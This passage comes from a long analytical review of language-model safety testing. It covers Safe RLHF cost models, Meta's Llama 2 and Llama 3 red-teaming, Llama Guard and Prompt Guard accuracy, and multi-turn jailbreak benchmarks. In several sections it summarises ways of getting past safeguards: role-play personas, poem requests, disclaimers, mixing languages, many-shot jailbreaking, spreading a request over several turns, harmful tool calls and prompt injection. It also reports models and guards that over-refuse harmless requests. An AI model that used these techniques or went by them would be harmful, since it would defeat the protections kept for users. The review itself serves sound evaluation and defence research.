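Dai and colleagues built the test set from three sources: prompts they wrote for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets after excluding those used in training, and 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, which they set aside. Beaver-v3 had therefore trained on attacks written by the same people in the same sessions as the ones set aside. Those attacks were also aimed at Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. The paper reports no new search for weaknesses in Beaver-v3, although two earlier searches had each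 found some.

The set has no multi-turn dialogues, long documents or tool use, and the paper gives no separate results for other languages. The 2.45% applies to single questions of the kinds the researchers already knew about.

Pandit and colleagues tested a Safe RLHF policy on 120 of their own jailbreak prompts and counted 98 of its answers (82%) as unsafe, compared with 14 for their new policy. The 82% is far above the 2.45% that Safe RLHF reported, but they used their own cost model to judge the answers, and they had trained it to mark anything that might help a criminal as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. When people compared the two policies on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, they preferred the new policy for harmlessness about 59% of the time. The Safe RLHF policy probably has weaknesses against unfamiliar attacks, but 82% likely overstates them.

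### Tests of the released cost models

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested the released version 1.0 cost model, which appears to come from the first round. Each test item pairs a prompt with a better and a worse answer. A model passes if it ranks the better answer higher, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Kind of prompt | Cost model | Reward model from the same project |
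|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 99.0% | 3.0% |
| Offensive requests | 100.0% | 28.0% |
| Harmful prompts from XSTest | 99.4% | 15.6% |
| Harmless prompts from XSTest with alarming words | 35.2% | 78.8% |
| Questions from Do Not Answer | 76.5% | 19.1% |

XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. On the harmless prompts, the cost model gave the answer a lower cost than the refusal only 35.2% of the time. A high cost for a harmless answer would be a mistake, but the benchmark counts a failure whenever the refusal has the lower cost, even if both responses score well below zero and so count as safe. Refusals are rarely harmful, so they can be expected to have low costs. Safe RLHF relies on the reward model to favour useful answers, and the reward model did so on 78.8% of these prompts.

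The result on Do Not Answer, a set of questions that a model should refuse, is more informative about missed harms. The cost model ranked the wrong answer higher on nearly a quarter of the 136 items. Only a few of the models that Lambert and colleagues tested did better, so these questions are hard for scorers in general. The cost model scored 67.8% on an older Anthropic test of harmlessness. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for such older preference data at between 60% and 70%, because its labellers often disagreed.

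These results cover data that the project didn't collect, and they show that the cost model learned more than the quirks of BeaverTails. But the safety items are single questions, with no category for role-play or for refusals that contain harm. The benchmark also checks only which answer scores better, while training under a cost limit depends on the scores' actual values too. A cost model that gave a harmful answer −2 and a refusal −5 would pass the benchmark, even though a negative cost counts the harmful answer as safe.

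Pandit and colleagues checked the scores of two cost models, their own and Safe RLHF's, against a cut-off. They used 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy and had human experts review the ones each model rated safe. Their own model rated 786 answers safe, and the experts agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's model rated only 94 safe, and the experts agreed on 86, so it had flagged at least 628 safe answers as harmful. In one example it flagged advice to call a locksmith, and in another a refusal that called a request dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues conclude that it responds to words such as "dangerous" and "lock picking" more than to meaning.

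The extent of the over-flagging is hard to believe. Training had pushed the Safe RLHF policies towards low costs, and Dai and colleagues' plots show costs below zero for most of Beaver-v3's answers, so a rate of 906 flagged answers in 1,000 suggests that the set-ups differed. Pandit and colleagues report Safe RLHF scores such as 0.80 and 0.70, and they may have rescaled the original scores or used a different cut-off. They were also promoting a competing method and drew the prompts from their own dataset.

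Pandit and colleagues offer an explanation for the false alarms that doesn't fit the published loss. Ranking five safe answers to the same prompt produces ten comparisons but only five labels. They argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels and push the cost of the least safe answer above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues print, every pair includes the labels of both answers, so five answers contribute ten comparison terms and 20 label terms.

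When the least safe answer has a score of zero, the slope of each label term in the loss pulls that score down with a strength of 0.5. The comparison in the same pair pushes it up with a strength of σ(C), where C is the other answer's score. If C is below zero, σ(C) is less than 0.5, so the downward pull is stronger in every such pair. If the cost model still scores safe answers above zero, the reason must lie elsewhere, perhaps in features that safe and harmful answers share, such as alarming words.

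Pandit and colleagues point out that a scorer relying on alarming words could also miss harm expressed politely, but their counts contain few such cases. Only eight of the 94 answers that the Safe RLHF cost model passed were unsafe, although a model that flags nearly everything will miss little. This evidence suggests that the released cost models err mainly towards caution. That makes it less likely that the first cost model approved Beaver-v1's bigoted speech, which was full of alarming words, and more likely that the policy had seldom played a character during training.

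Researchers still use these cost models as judges. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) scores harm with the unified version on answers of up to 2,048 tokens. The longest of these answers are four times as long as anything the cost models from the three rounds trained on.

### Safety scorers on unfamiliar data

A policy's answers change as it trains, so a cost model can end up scoring answers unlike those it was trained on, even if nobody writes a new kind of prompt. Statisticians call this a distribution shift. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that as a policy's answers gradually move away from those the reward model learned from, the scores become less reliable and easier to exploit. By the end of Safe RLHF's first round, a cost model trained on Alpaca's answers was scoring a policy that wrote quite differently. Collecting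 new answers and labels for each round reduces this problem but can't remove it within a round.

How much a shift from the training data lowers a scorer's accuracy depends on what changes and how the scorer is built. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested general reward models, not safety scorers. In one set of results, a reward model was right on 98% of comparisons like those in its training data, 92% when the wording changed, and 56% in a different subject area, which is barely better than guessing. A second design, which derives the score from the language model's own word probabilities, fell to 52% when only the wording changed. So a developer can't assume that a scorer will handle a rephrased request just because another scorer did.

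Guard classifiers provide more direct evidence about safety. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guards' results on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. Every guard did worse on the new prompts. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the best score on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian lost only 6.5 points. With 145 prompts, small differences mean little, and the new prompts may also have been harder. The researchers also suspect that some guards had trained on the public benchmarks, which would make their high scores misleading.

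A fairer way to measure the gap is to train on several datasets and test on a different one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts and finds that they do much worse than in ordinary testing, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. The 95.62% for Safe RLHF's first cost model comes from ordinary testing. The researchers add that even a small gap guarantees little, because attackers adapt and existing datasets can't include attacks that haven't been invented yet.

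Scorers can withstand some unfamiliar attacks. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), template-based attacks got past fine-tuned safety classifiers only 1% of the time. An automated method that repeatedly rewrites a request succeeded 3.3% of the time, although the researchers gave it a reduced number of tries. The classifiers were much more vulnerable to attacks computed from their own internals, but an outsider would struggle to carry these out without a copy of the classifier.

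The same paper cites research in which a small drift in a classifier's inputs made its accuracy collapse while its confidence stayed high. An operator who watches only for uncertain scores would miss this failure. The researchers therefore propose monitoring the classifier's outputs over time and raising an alarm when their overall pattern changes.

Thin coverage can also leave gaps when a method has no separate scorer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) studied a method that trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time in harm categories with less than 5% of the training data, and 16.5% of the time in the others. The rare categories might also be harder, so the amount of data may not explain the gap. Changing how the training used the data reduced the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%, which suggests that a developer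 can repair much of the weakness without finding more examples. But these categories had at least some examples, whereas a first round may contain no role-play at all.

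## From Llama 2 to Llama 3: languages, long context and tools enter the rounds

Meta red-teamed Llama 2, a family of open models, in 2023. According to *Llama 2*, Meta told the people writing adversarial prompts to vary both the topic, or risk category, and the form, or attack vector. The risk categories were crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. The attack vectors included false premises, misspelling, metaphor, role-play and languages other than English.

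Llama 2's rounds therefore began with more forms of attack than Anthropic's 2022 data or Safe RLHF's first round. But they produced little or no safety data for the abilities Meta added later. The first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, were still meant for English. In July 2024 Meta released a version that could converse in eight languages, take in about 128,000 tokens instead of Llama 2's 4,000, and call software tools. Each of these abilities gave users new ways to elicit known kinds of harmful output.

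### Red-teaming Llama 2

More than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, including employees, contractors and outside vendors. Some specialized in cybersecurity, election fraud, law, civil rights or creative writing, expertise that Ganguli and colleagues had wanted at Anthropic. Meta gave the participants definitions of the risk categories and a few examples, then put each of them in a subteam that concentrated on one category or attack vector, so some people were assigned to try long dialogues. Anthropic's crowdworkers had chosen their own attacks and mostly tried to elicit insults.

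The testers could write prompts and earlier messages in other languages, which Meta already knew could get around safety training, but they looked only for harmful answers in English. A harmful answer in German to a harmful question in German would have fallen outside the exercise. Llama 2 wasn't very good at German. About 90% of its pretraining text was English, and German, the next most common language Meta identified, made up 0.17%. Meta warned that the model's performance outside English "remains fragile" and advised caution in using it.

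Testers found that early versions of Llama 2 gave harmful answers without comment. Slightly later versions would call a request inappropriate and then fulfil it anyway, a failure that Dai and colleagues also report in Safe RLHF, where they call it partial harmfulness. Asking for a song, story or poem reliably produced material that the model otherwise withheld, and surrounding the request with positive language often did too. Meta says that its latest versions had stopped calling requests inappropriate and then fulfilling them.

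Meta repeated the red-teaming over several months and calculated how many successful prompts each expert created per hour. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The rate is useful because it reflects how much work an attack takes, but it depends heavily on who is attacking and what they try. If testers spend most of their time on variations of attacks that Meta has already trained against, the rate will fall even if an unfamiliar attack would work immediately.

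Meta also retested each new version with the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, and on average 90% of them no longer worked. Meta postponed releasing its 34-billion-parameter model because it hadn't had time to red-team it sufficiently.

For the final safety evaluation, Meta used 1,351 single-turn prompts and 623 multi-turn ones. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. Multi-turn conversations tended to produce more violations across the models Meta compared. A single-turn test would have missed this weakness in Falcon, another open model. Falcon did particularly well on single prompts, largely because its answers were only a sentence or two long, but much worse in dialogue. Meta suggested that Falcon's developers had not fine-tuned it on multi-turn data. Meta wrote both the prompts and the rating standards, and acknowledged that the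 standards probably favoured its own models.

### How the findings entered training

After each exercise, Meta looked at how long the dialogues were, which risks they covered and how severe the harms were. It used the results to guide later safety training, which included the red-team data.

Annotators first wrote adversarial prompts and safe answers to them. After a few thousand of these, Meta found that the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators' own, and switched to comparisons, in which an annotator wrote a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer and then chose the safer of the model's replies. Meta trained a safety reward model on these choices and reused the adversarial prompts when training the policy.

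This safety reward model was probably better at recognising harm in a dialogue than Safe RLHF's cost model, which was trained only on short, single-turn exchanges. Meta's helpfulness and safety comparisons together averaged 3.9 turns and about 800 tokens. Meta collected new comparisons every week using the latest versions of its chat model, because it had found that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike those it was trained on.

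Even so, the way Meta combined its two reward models could let harm go unnoticed. Meta had tagged the training prompts that seemed likely to provoke unsafe answers. Training used the safety score for answers to tagged prompts and for any other answer whose safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for the rest. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

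Suppose the library used this rule and tagged every question about how a novel ends, but not a request for a bedtime story told by the novel's villain. In the story, the model confesses to the murder, and the safety reward model scores the confession 0.3. That score is poor but above 0.15, and the prompt has no tag, so training rewards the confession for being a good bedtime story. New forms of request are the most likely to go untagged, since taggers may not see anything wrong with them. The 55% was measured on a test set of adversarial prompts, and the share caught among innocent-looking ones could be higher or lower.

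Meta also tested how much safety data it needed. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varied the safety examples from none to about 100,000. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared. But the scores came from the safety reward model, so any harm it couldn't detect wouldn't have appeared in the results.

The extra data also made the model refuse more harmless questions. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's ordinary helpfulness tests. It wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet.

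### What the Llama 3 red team found

For Llama 3, Meta's red team tested the model's abilities one at a time and then in combination. The team included specialists who spoke other languages and knew which content caused trouble in particular markets. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the team's findings in words, without an hourly success rate to compare with Llama 2's 0.45.

Conversations over several turns again led to more harmful answers. Once the model had begun to write violating content, it often had difficulty recovering, and Meta expected this to become more common as models handled longer contexts. In the persona tests from 2025, however, models refused harmful requests more often as a dialogue went on. Long conversations may make a model less safe only when the user keeps pushing it toward harmful content.

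Personas worked both when testers gave the model a harmful character and when they played a harmless character themselves, which disguised why they were asking. A developer who checks only for harmful characters given to the model will miss the second approach. Testers also had more success when they asked for warnings and disclaimers along with the content. Meta guesses that this let the model comply in a way that resembled its safety training. If so, a safety scorer might also wrongly rate a response as safer because it includes a disclaimer.

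Mixing languages in one conversation could easily draw more violations than using a single language. Low-resource languages also drew violations. Meta's possible explanations are too little safety data, safety training that carried over poorly, and less attention in testing. But the answers in these languages were often too poor to be of much use to an attacker. When prompts used slang or cultural references, the model sometimes seemed to comply but had misunderstood the reference, so its answer wasn't really harmful. A test that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack will therefore exaggerate the danger in languages that the model handles badly.

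Tool use added failures that don't always appear in the model's reply. When testers asked early versions for several tool calls at once, one of them harmful, the model sometimes made them all. Testers could also get the model to send a tool a harmful query it would normally refuse to run, then use other techniques to reach the results. The library's model might likewise search the web for the ending, then decline to name the murderer. A scorer that read only the reply would pass it as a refusal.

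### Safety data for languages, long contexts and tools

Meta trained Llama 3 with a simpler method than it used for Llama 2. It fine-tuned the policy on examples of good answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of having it write new ones for a reward model to score. The policy still learns only from the situations in its data, and its behaviour in other situations depends on how well it generalises.

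Meta generated variations on prompts written by people to cover more situations, and based some of them on newly discovered kinds of attack. One of its tools, Rainbow Teaming, searches for prompts that differ from each other in several specified respects. Meta also collected borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble adversarial ones, to limit false refusals. It reports that data quality mattered more than quantity, and that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model.

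#### Languages

Because safety training in English carried over poorly to other languages, Meta collected safety data for every language it supported. Some languages benefited from data in other languages, while some needed more of their own. Meta added adversarial and borderline prompts gradually, tracking both the violation rate and the false refusal rate.

Native speakers wrote test prompts in each language, and Meta sometimes added translations of its English prompts. Native speakers can ask about local insults, laws or political disputes that no English prompt mentions. With Llama Guard checking its inputs and outputs, the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters) was at least as safe as two competing systems in every supported language. Without Llama Guard, it had fewer violations than a competing open model but refused more harmless requests.

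#### Long contexts

Llama 3's longer context made many-shot jailbreaking possible. In this attack, the attacker fills the prompt with a made-up conversation in which an assistant keeps answering harmful questions, then adds a real question at the end. Language models pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, so the model may answer that question too. Llama 2's testers could hardly have found this, because fitting 256 such exchanges into its 4,000-token context would leave about 16 tokens for each question and answer together.

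Meta responded by fine-tuning Llama 3 on prompts that contained unsafe demonstrations but ended with a safe answer. It then tested the model with invented histories of harmful exchanges followed by an unrelated final prompt. Meta reports that the training greatly reduced violations, even with 256 demonstrations, and had little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

The many-shot test, however, has no matching set of harmless prompts, so the finding about false refusals must come from other tests. A forum moderator might paste in 200 abusive messages and ask for help sorting them. A model that had learned to treat any long prompt full of harmful text as an attack could refuse, and the many-shot test wouldn't detect this.

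In its other long-context test, Meta gave models long documents containing information that someone could misuse and asked questions about them. On both tests, Llama 3 405B had fewer violations and fewer false refusals than one competitor. It was also much safer than another competitor, but refused more harmless questions.

#### Tools

Meta's benchmark for tool safety covered only web search. On it, Llama 3 405B was much safer than the one competitor tested but wrongly refused harmless requests slightly more often. Meta acknowledged that tool use is hard to make fully safe because tools vary so much.

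A separate set of cybersecurity tests covered other tools. When prompts tried to misuse a code interpreter, which lets the model run programs, Llama 3 405B complied 10.4% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter model 3.8%. Prompt injections, inputs written to override an application's instructions, succeeded against the 405B model 21.7% of the time. Developers therefore couldn't use good results on search to predict what would happen once the model could run code, let alone send email or cancel a library reservation.

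Meta states that outsiders can't reproduce its results for languages, long contexts and search, because the benchmarks are internal. It also doesn't name the competitors. As in Safe RLHF, the red team's findings went into both the tests and the training data, so the results are better evidence that Meta fixed the failures it knew about than that few unknown failures remained.

### Llama Guard 3 across the new settings

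Alongside these models, Meta released Llama Guard 3, a downloadable version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers. Meta began with the original Llama Guard's English data and added prompts and answers for other languages and tool use. To get more unsafe answers for training, it prompted a language model in ways that stopped it refusing, then had Llama 3 label the results. People and Llama 3 both helped clean the data. Relying on Llama 3's judgement takes less human work, but the guard may inherit its mistakes about what counts as harmful.

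Meta published the guard's results on answers in three settings. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe answers that the guard flags.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.947 | 0.931 | 4.0% |
| Other languages | 0.929 | 0.805 | 3.3% |
| Tool use | 0.774 | 0.884 | 17.6% |

In languages other than English, the guard misses nearly 20 of every 100 unsafe answers, compared with seven in English, but raises slightly fewer false alarms. In tool use it misses about 12 in 100 and wrongly flags more than four times as many safe answers as in English. Training on more examples of harmful answers in the weaker languages might reduce the misses there, whereas tool use seems to call for more examples of harmless tool calls that look suspicious. The three tests contain different material, so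 some of the differences could come from harder cases.

False alarms would be a bigger burden than the precision figures suggest. Those figures imply that about 40% of the answers in Meta's tool-use test were unsafe, far more than most operators would see. If 100 of 10,000 tool-use answers were unsafe, the guard would catch 88 of them at the published rates and also flag about 1,740 safe answers. With the same share of unsafe answers in English, it would catch 93 and flag about 400 safe ones. An operator who gets about 20 false alarms for every unsafe answer caught may well raise the cut-off for flagging answers, and the guard will then miss more unsafe ones.

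Meta also measured the effect of adding the guard to Llama 3 405B. The guard can check only the model's answers or both the answers and the user's prompts. The figures below are changes relative to the model without the guard, so a 100% rise in false refusals means they doubled.

| Language | Violations, answers checked | False refusals, answers checked | Violations, both checked | False refusals, both checked |
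|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −75% | +25% | −86% | +102% |
| French | −45% | +4% | −59% | +29% |
| German | −60% | +14% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | +14% | −71% | +62% |
| Italian | −34% | +5% | −48% | +29% |
| Portuguese | −57% | +13% | −65% | +39% |
| Spanish | −50% | +10% | −60% | +27% |
| Thai | −39% | +8% | −51% | +39% |

The guard removed the largest share of violations in English, as expected from its training data. The amount of text available in a language can't fully explain the order of the other languages, since Italian improved the least and Hindi improved more than French. The prompts also differed between languages, as did the violations Llama 3 produced without the guard.

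Checking prompts as well as answers removed a further 8 to 17 percentage points of the violations, but false refusals rose much more steeply. In English, they were a quarter above the model's own rate when the guard checked only answers, and double that rate when it checked both. Because the guard checks a prompt before the model answers, it can block requests the model would have answered safely. Meta reported the guard's effect by harm category only for English, so a developer launching a service in Thai couldn't tell from these results which topics needed extra attention.

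#### Prompt Guard

Meta released Prompt Guard, a much smaller classifier with 86 million parameters, to detect attacks rather than harmful topics. It flags jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material from someone other than the user, such as a web page.

| Test data | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks like those in training | 99.9% | 0.4% |
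| Injections like those in training | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| English jailbreaks from a different source | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Machine-translated jailbreaks | 91.5% | 5.3% |
| Indirect injections from a cybersecurity benchmark | 71.4% | 1.0% |

Meta's conclusion that Prompt Guard generalises well is fair for English jailbreaks, but the classifier missed more than a quarter of the indirect injections. The translated test is probably also easier than real use, because machine translations of English attacks don't usually contain the slang and mixed languages that Meta's red team found troublesome.

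Prompt Guard scored most of the injections it missed above nearly all the harmless text, but below its cut-off. Its AUC on the same data was 0.996, where 1 means that a classifier scores every attack above every harmless input. Lowering the cut-off for this kind of input would catch more injections. As with Safe RLHF's cost model, good ranking doesn't guarantee a good cut-off, and a developer has to test the scorer on the new kind of data to discover that the cut-off is wrong.

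### What Meta has published since Llama 3

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes by outsiders, it supports 12 languages and accepts images. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page lists a context window of up to 10 million tokens for one version, nearly 80 times Llama 3's. ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' policies, quotes Meta's model card as describing repeated red-teaming, with particular attention to child safety, cyberattacks, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. This list of topics doesn't show how thoroughly Meta tested 10-million-token prompts.

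Meta added multilingual data and examples containing several images for the accompanying Llama Guard 4. It reports that the model "roughly matches or exceeds" Llama Guard 3 in English, other languages and mixed text and images. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts reduced violations more than checking answers did, but also led to more refusals.

In April 2026, Meta promised that a new series of safety reports would explain "where our evaluations fell short, and how we closed those gaps". Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published that month for the model that then ran its Meta AI assistant, discloses more than the Llama 3 paper about some attacks but less about everyday content safety. Meta tested the assistant on dozens of categories of harm, in many languages and with different kinds of input, but chose not to publish the violation rates. It says only that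 the assistant met internal thresholds, set partly by comparison with competitors. Readers outside Meta therefore can't tell from the report whether safety still lags in languages other than English.

Cyberattacks are an exception. Meta translated 600 harmful requests into several languages and also tried Hindi in Roman letters. Muse Spark complied with 1.5% of them in English and 1.3% to 3.1% in the others, with the highest rate in romanised Hindi. That's a small gap, but the requests were all undisguised and on one topic.

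The April report includes a much harder test of disguised requests, in which Meta tried a series of attacks on each of 202 harmful requests until one worked. Meta first asked plainly, then used published templates, then more elaborate single prompts, and finally an automated attacker that could exchange up to five turns with the model. The attacks succeeded for 44.6% of the requests against Muse Spark, 31.7% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.7% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta wrote that multi-turn jailbreaks "remain an unsolved problem" for its own model and others.

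The Meta AI assistant, which adds product instructions and extra safeguards to Muse Spark, did worse on this test than Muse Spark alone. Attacks succeeded on 63% of requests, or 52% after Meta revised the instructions. Meta traced most of the difference to those instructions, which made the model more willing to comply and sometimes conflicted with its safety training. A red team that tested only the underlying model would have underestimated the risk to people using the product.

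Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives a success rate of 0.5% for the new model on a test with the same name as April's, compared with 25.2% for its predecessor. But the predecessor's figure was 44.6% in April, and the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell between the two reports, from 81.7% to 51.0%. The test has probably changed, so only the figures within the July report are comparable. They still show a large improvement, and the new model also refused fewer harmless prompts on a public benchmark, 4.8% compared with 8.0%.

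Meta has made Muse Spark 1.1 available to outside developers, who can connect it to their own tools. The July report gives results for harmful tasks and prompt injections in that setting, but it has no content safety section like the one in April's report.

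## Multi-turn escalation: from automated dialogue tests to multi-turn training

Meta's red teams drew more harmful answers in conversations than with single prompts. Safe RLHF and BeaverTails trained only on single exchanges. People can hold only so many test conversations, so several groups have built models that hold adversarial conversations automatically. These groups found that many models become less safe over a few turns. It's harder to tell how much of the decline comes from the dialogue and how much from asking more than once.

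### How acceptable messages add up to harm

Some facts are harmful only when combined. A follow-up question such as "And the niece?" can also be impossible to judge without the earlier turns. Because a language model continues the text in front of it, its earlier answers influence the next one. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated test, built at Amazon, that probes a topic until the model has written enough about it to override its safety training.

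Suppose a novel has four suspects, and a reader asks the library's model about them one at a time. The cost model scores each answer twice, once with only the latest question and once with the whole conversation. An answer that scores above zero counts as harmful.

| Turn | The model's answer | Score without earlier turns | Score with earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gardener is innocent. | −3 | −3 |
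| 2 | The doctor is innocent. | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | The niece is innocent. | −2 | +3 |
| 4 | The reader might enjoy another novel. | −5 | −5 |

The third answer leaves only the butler, so it gives away the ending. Whether the library detects this depends on how it combines the four scores into one.

| Score for the conversation | Without earlier turns | With earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Last | −5 | −5 |
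| Mean | −3.25 | −1.5 |
| Worst | −2 | +3 |

Only the worst score from a cost model that was given the earlier turns is above zero. The last score fails in both columns because the reader changed the subject after learning the ending. In the mean, three safe answers offset the harmful one, as can happen with the average cost in Safe RLHF. Without the earlier turns, even the worst score is below zero, because no single answer names the murderer.

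Judging a conversation by its worst score causes more false alarms as the conversation gets longer. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4% of safe English answers in Meta's test. If such mistakes were independent, an operator who blocked a conversation after any flag would wrongly block 15% of safe four-turn conversations and 56% of safe 20-turn ones. Mistakes probably cluster by topic, so the real figures would be lower but would still rise with length.

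A scorer also has to interpret the earlier turns correctly. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine et al., 2024) split disguised harmful requests over several messages and tested two guards on them, the existing NeMo Guardrails and one the researchers built. When GPT-3.5 made the decisions, both guards missed more attacks if they had access to the whole conversation. NeMo Guardrails missed 62.2% instead of 45.5%, and the researchers' guard missed 17.5% instead of 5.2%.

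When both guards used GPT-4 to decide what to flag, neither missed an attack, but NeMo Guardrails flagged 96.1% of harmless conversations that used the same disguise. The researchers' guard flagged 2.1% of these, but 35.7% of harmless conversations containing alarming words. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that both guards often react to such words rather than to what the user is asking.

### Amazon's test: five turns in seven languages

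The Amazon test, MM-ART, starts with opening messages in seven categories of harm. People wrote some of these, small language models wrote more like them, and the rest came from a public benchmark. After each reply from the model being tested, a second model reads the conversation and writes the next message, keeping to the same category of harm. This second model works only in English, so software translates its messages into the test language and the replies back into English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judges whether each reply is safe.

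Singhania and colleagues tested six models from Meta, Mistral and Cohere in five-turn conversations in English, Spanish, French, German, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Their attack success rate at a given turn is the share of conversations that have produced at least one unsafe reply by that turn.

| Language | After one turn | After five turns |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21% | 36% |
| Japanese | 34% | 62% |

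The rise from 21% to 36% is the basis for the paper's headline finding that models are 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. The other headline figure, "up to 195%" more in other languages, compares five turns of Japanese with one turn of English. Japanese was the worst of the six other languages on average, and Meta doesn't officially support it in the Llama models. Both figures cover four of the six models, excluding the two smallest Llama models, which had performed poorly on safety.

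Switching to Japanese alone added 13 percentage points, and four more turns alone added 15. With both changes the rate reached 62%, above the 49% expected if the effects simply added up, so each seems to increase the other's effect. Singhania and colleagues think this happens because safety training data consists mostly of short English conversations, but they couldn't check because they had no access to that data.

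Most of the increase came early. In relative terms, the rate rose by 30% to 40% between the first and second turns, but by only 5% to 7% between the fourth and fifth. A developer who can run only short test conversations would therefore still find much of the weakness this attacker can expose.

The choice of judge made a bigger difference than the number of turns. When the researchers replaced Claude with Llama Guard 3, the success rates fell to between a quarter and a fifth of their previous level. They read some of the conversations and concluded that Llama Guard had missed many unsafe replies. But they had given it the same instructions as Claude, and it might have done better with the format Meta trained it on.

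### A five-round test built on Anthropic's dialogues

BeaverTails had reduced Anthropic's dialogues to single questions, but *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used the full dialogues to train an attacker. Developers usually train a chat model to predict the assistant's side of a conversation. This model was trained to predict the crowdworkers' side instead, and it learned to press a point after a first reply, as they had.

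The attacker started with 2,000 opening questions and talked to six open models for five rounds. A safety reward model scored every answer. Average scores fell steadily for Alpaca, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Beaver-v1, the model from Safe RLHF's first training round. Scores for Mistral and Zephyr fell at first and then recovered.

Beaver-v1 and Llama 2 nevertheless did better than most of the other models on a second measure, which counts conversations where the score drops sharply from one answer to the next. An average alone wouldn't distinguish these sharp drops from a gradual decline.

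The steady decline is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers trained their scorer only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If the scorer took two points off every answer in the fifth round, both scores in each pair would fall equally and the loss wouldn't change. Training therefore doesn't ensure that scores are comparable between rounds, and some of the decline could be drift in the scorer. The recovery of Mistral and Zephyr suggests that drift isn't the whole explanation, since a uniform drift would have lowered their scores too. The researchers also trained the scorer partly on the Safe RLHF project's own data, so its scores for Beaver-v1 may be biased in either direction.

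How much a model's scores drop also depends on the attacker. Zhang and colleagues had their attacker try several messages in each round and trained it further on those that drew the lowest-scoring answers. Sharp drops then became more common in all three models they retested, and the increase was larger for models that had resisted better before, such as Llama 2.

### Dialogue or extra attempts?

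MM-ART counts a conversation as a success if any reply so far was unsafe, so its success rate can't fall as the conversation gets longer, and each new message adds another chance to succeed. If every message had an independent 21% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 69% of the time. The actual rate of 36% is much lower, as we would expect when the messages stay on one topic, but the extra chances could still account for all of the increase.

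A clean test would compare one five-turn conversation with five separate conversations, each opening with a reworded version of the request. Singhania and colleagues don't report such a test. The closest evidence comes from *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same adversarial conversations repeatedly.

MultiBreak is a set of 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests. To build it, the researchers trained language models to write adversarial conversations and tested them on five other models. They kept the conversations that worked on many of the models, rewrote those that worked on only some, and retrained the writing models on the successful ones.

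The table shows the share of conversations that worked at least once on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Llama Guard labeled the answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 92.6% of a sample of MultiBreak answers from this model.

| Set of conversations | One try | Five tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | 6.3% | 16.9% | 23.8% |
| RedQueen | 7.0% | 21.2% | 33.6% |
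| SafeDialBench | 11.8% | 26.7% | 35.3% |
| MHJ (written by people) | 48.8% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| MultiBreak | 68.2% | 91.3% | 93.8% |

Only the model's random choice of words changes between tries, yet five tries raised the success rate by amounts ranging from 34% for MultiBreak to 203% for RedQueen. MM-ART's 71% increase falls within this range, so repetition without escalation could produce an increase of that size.

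Song and colleagues argue that dialogue matters in its own right. They found that their conversations succeeded more often than single prompts aimed at the same harms, and that the advantage grew with the number of turns. But a different model wrote the single prompts, and the researchers had selected the conversations for their success. The comparison shows that MultiBreak's conversations are strong attacks, but it is weaker evidence of what a single prompt of equal quality would achieve.

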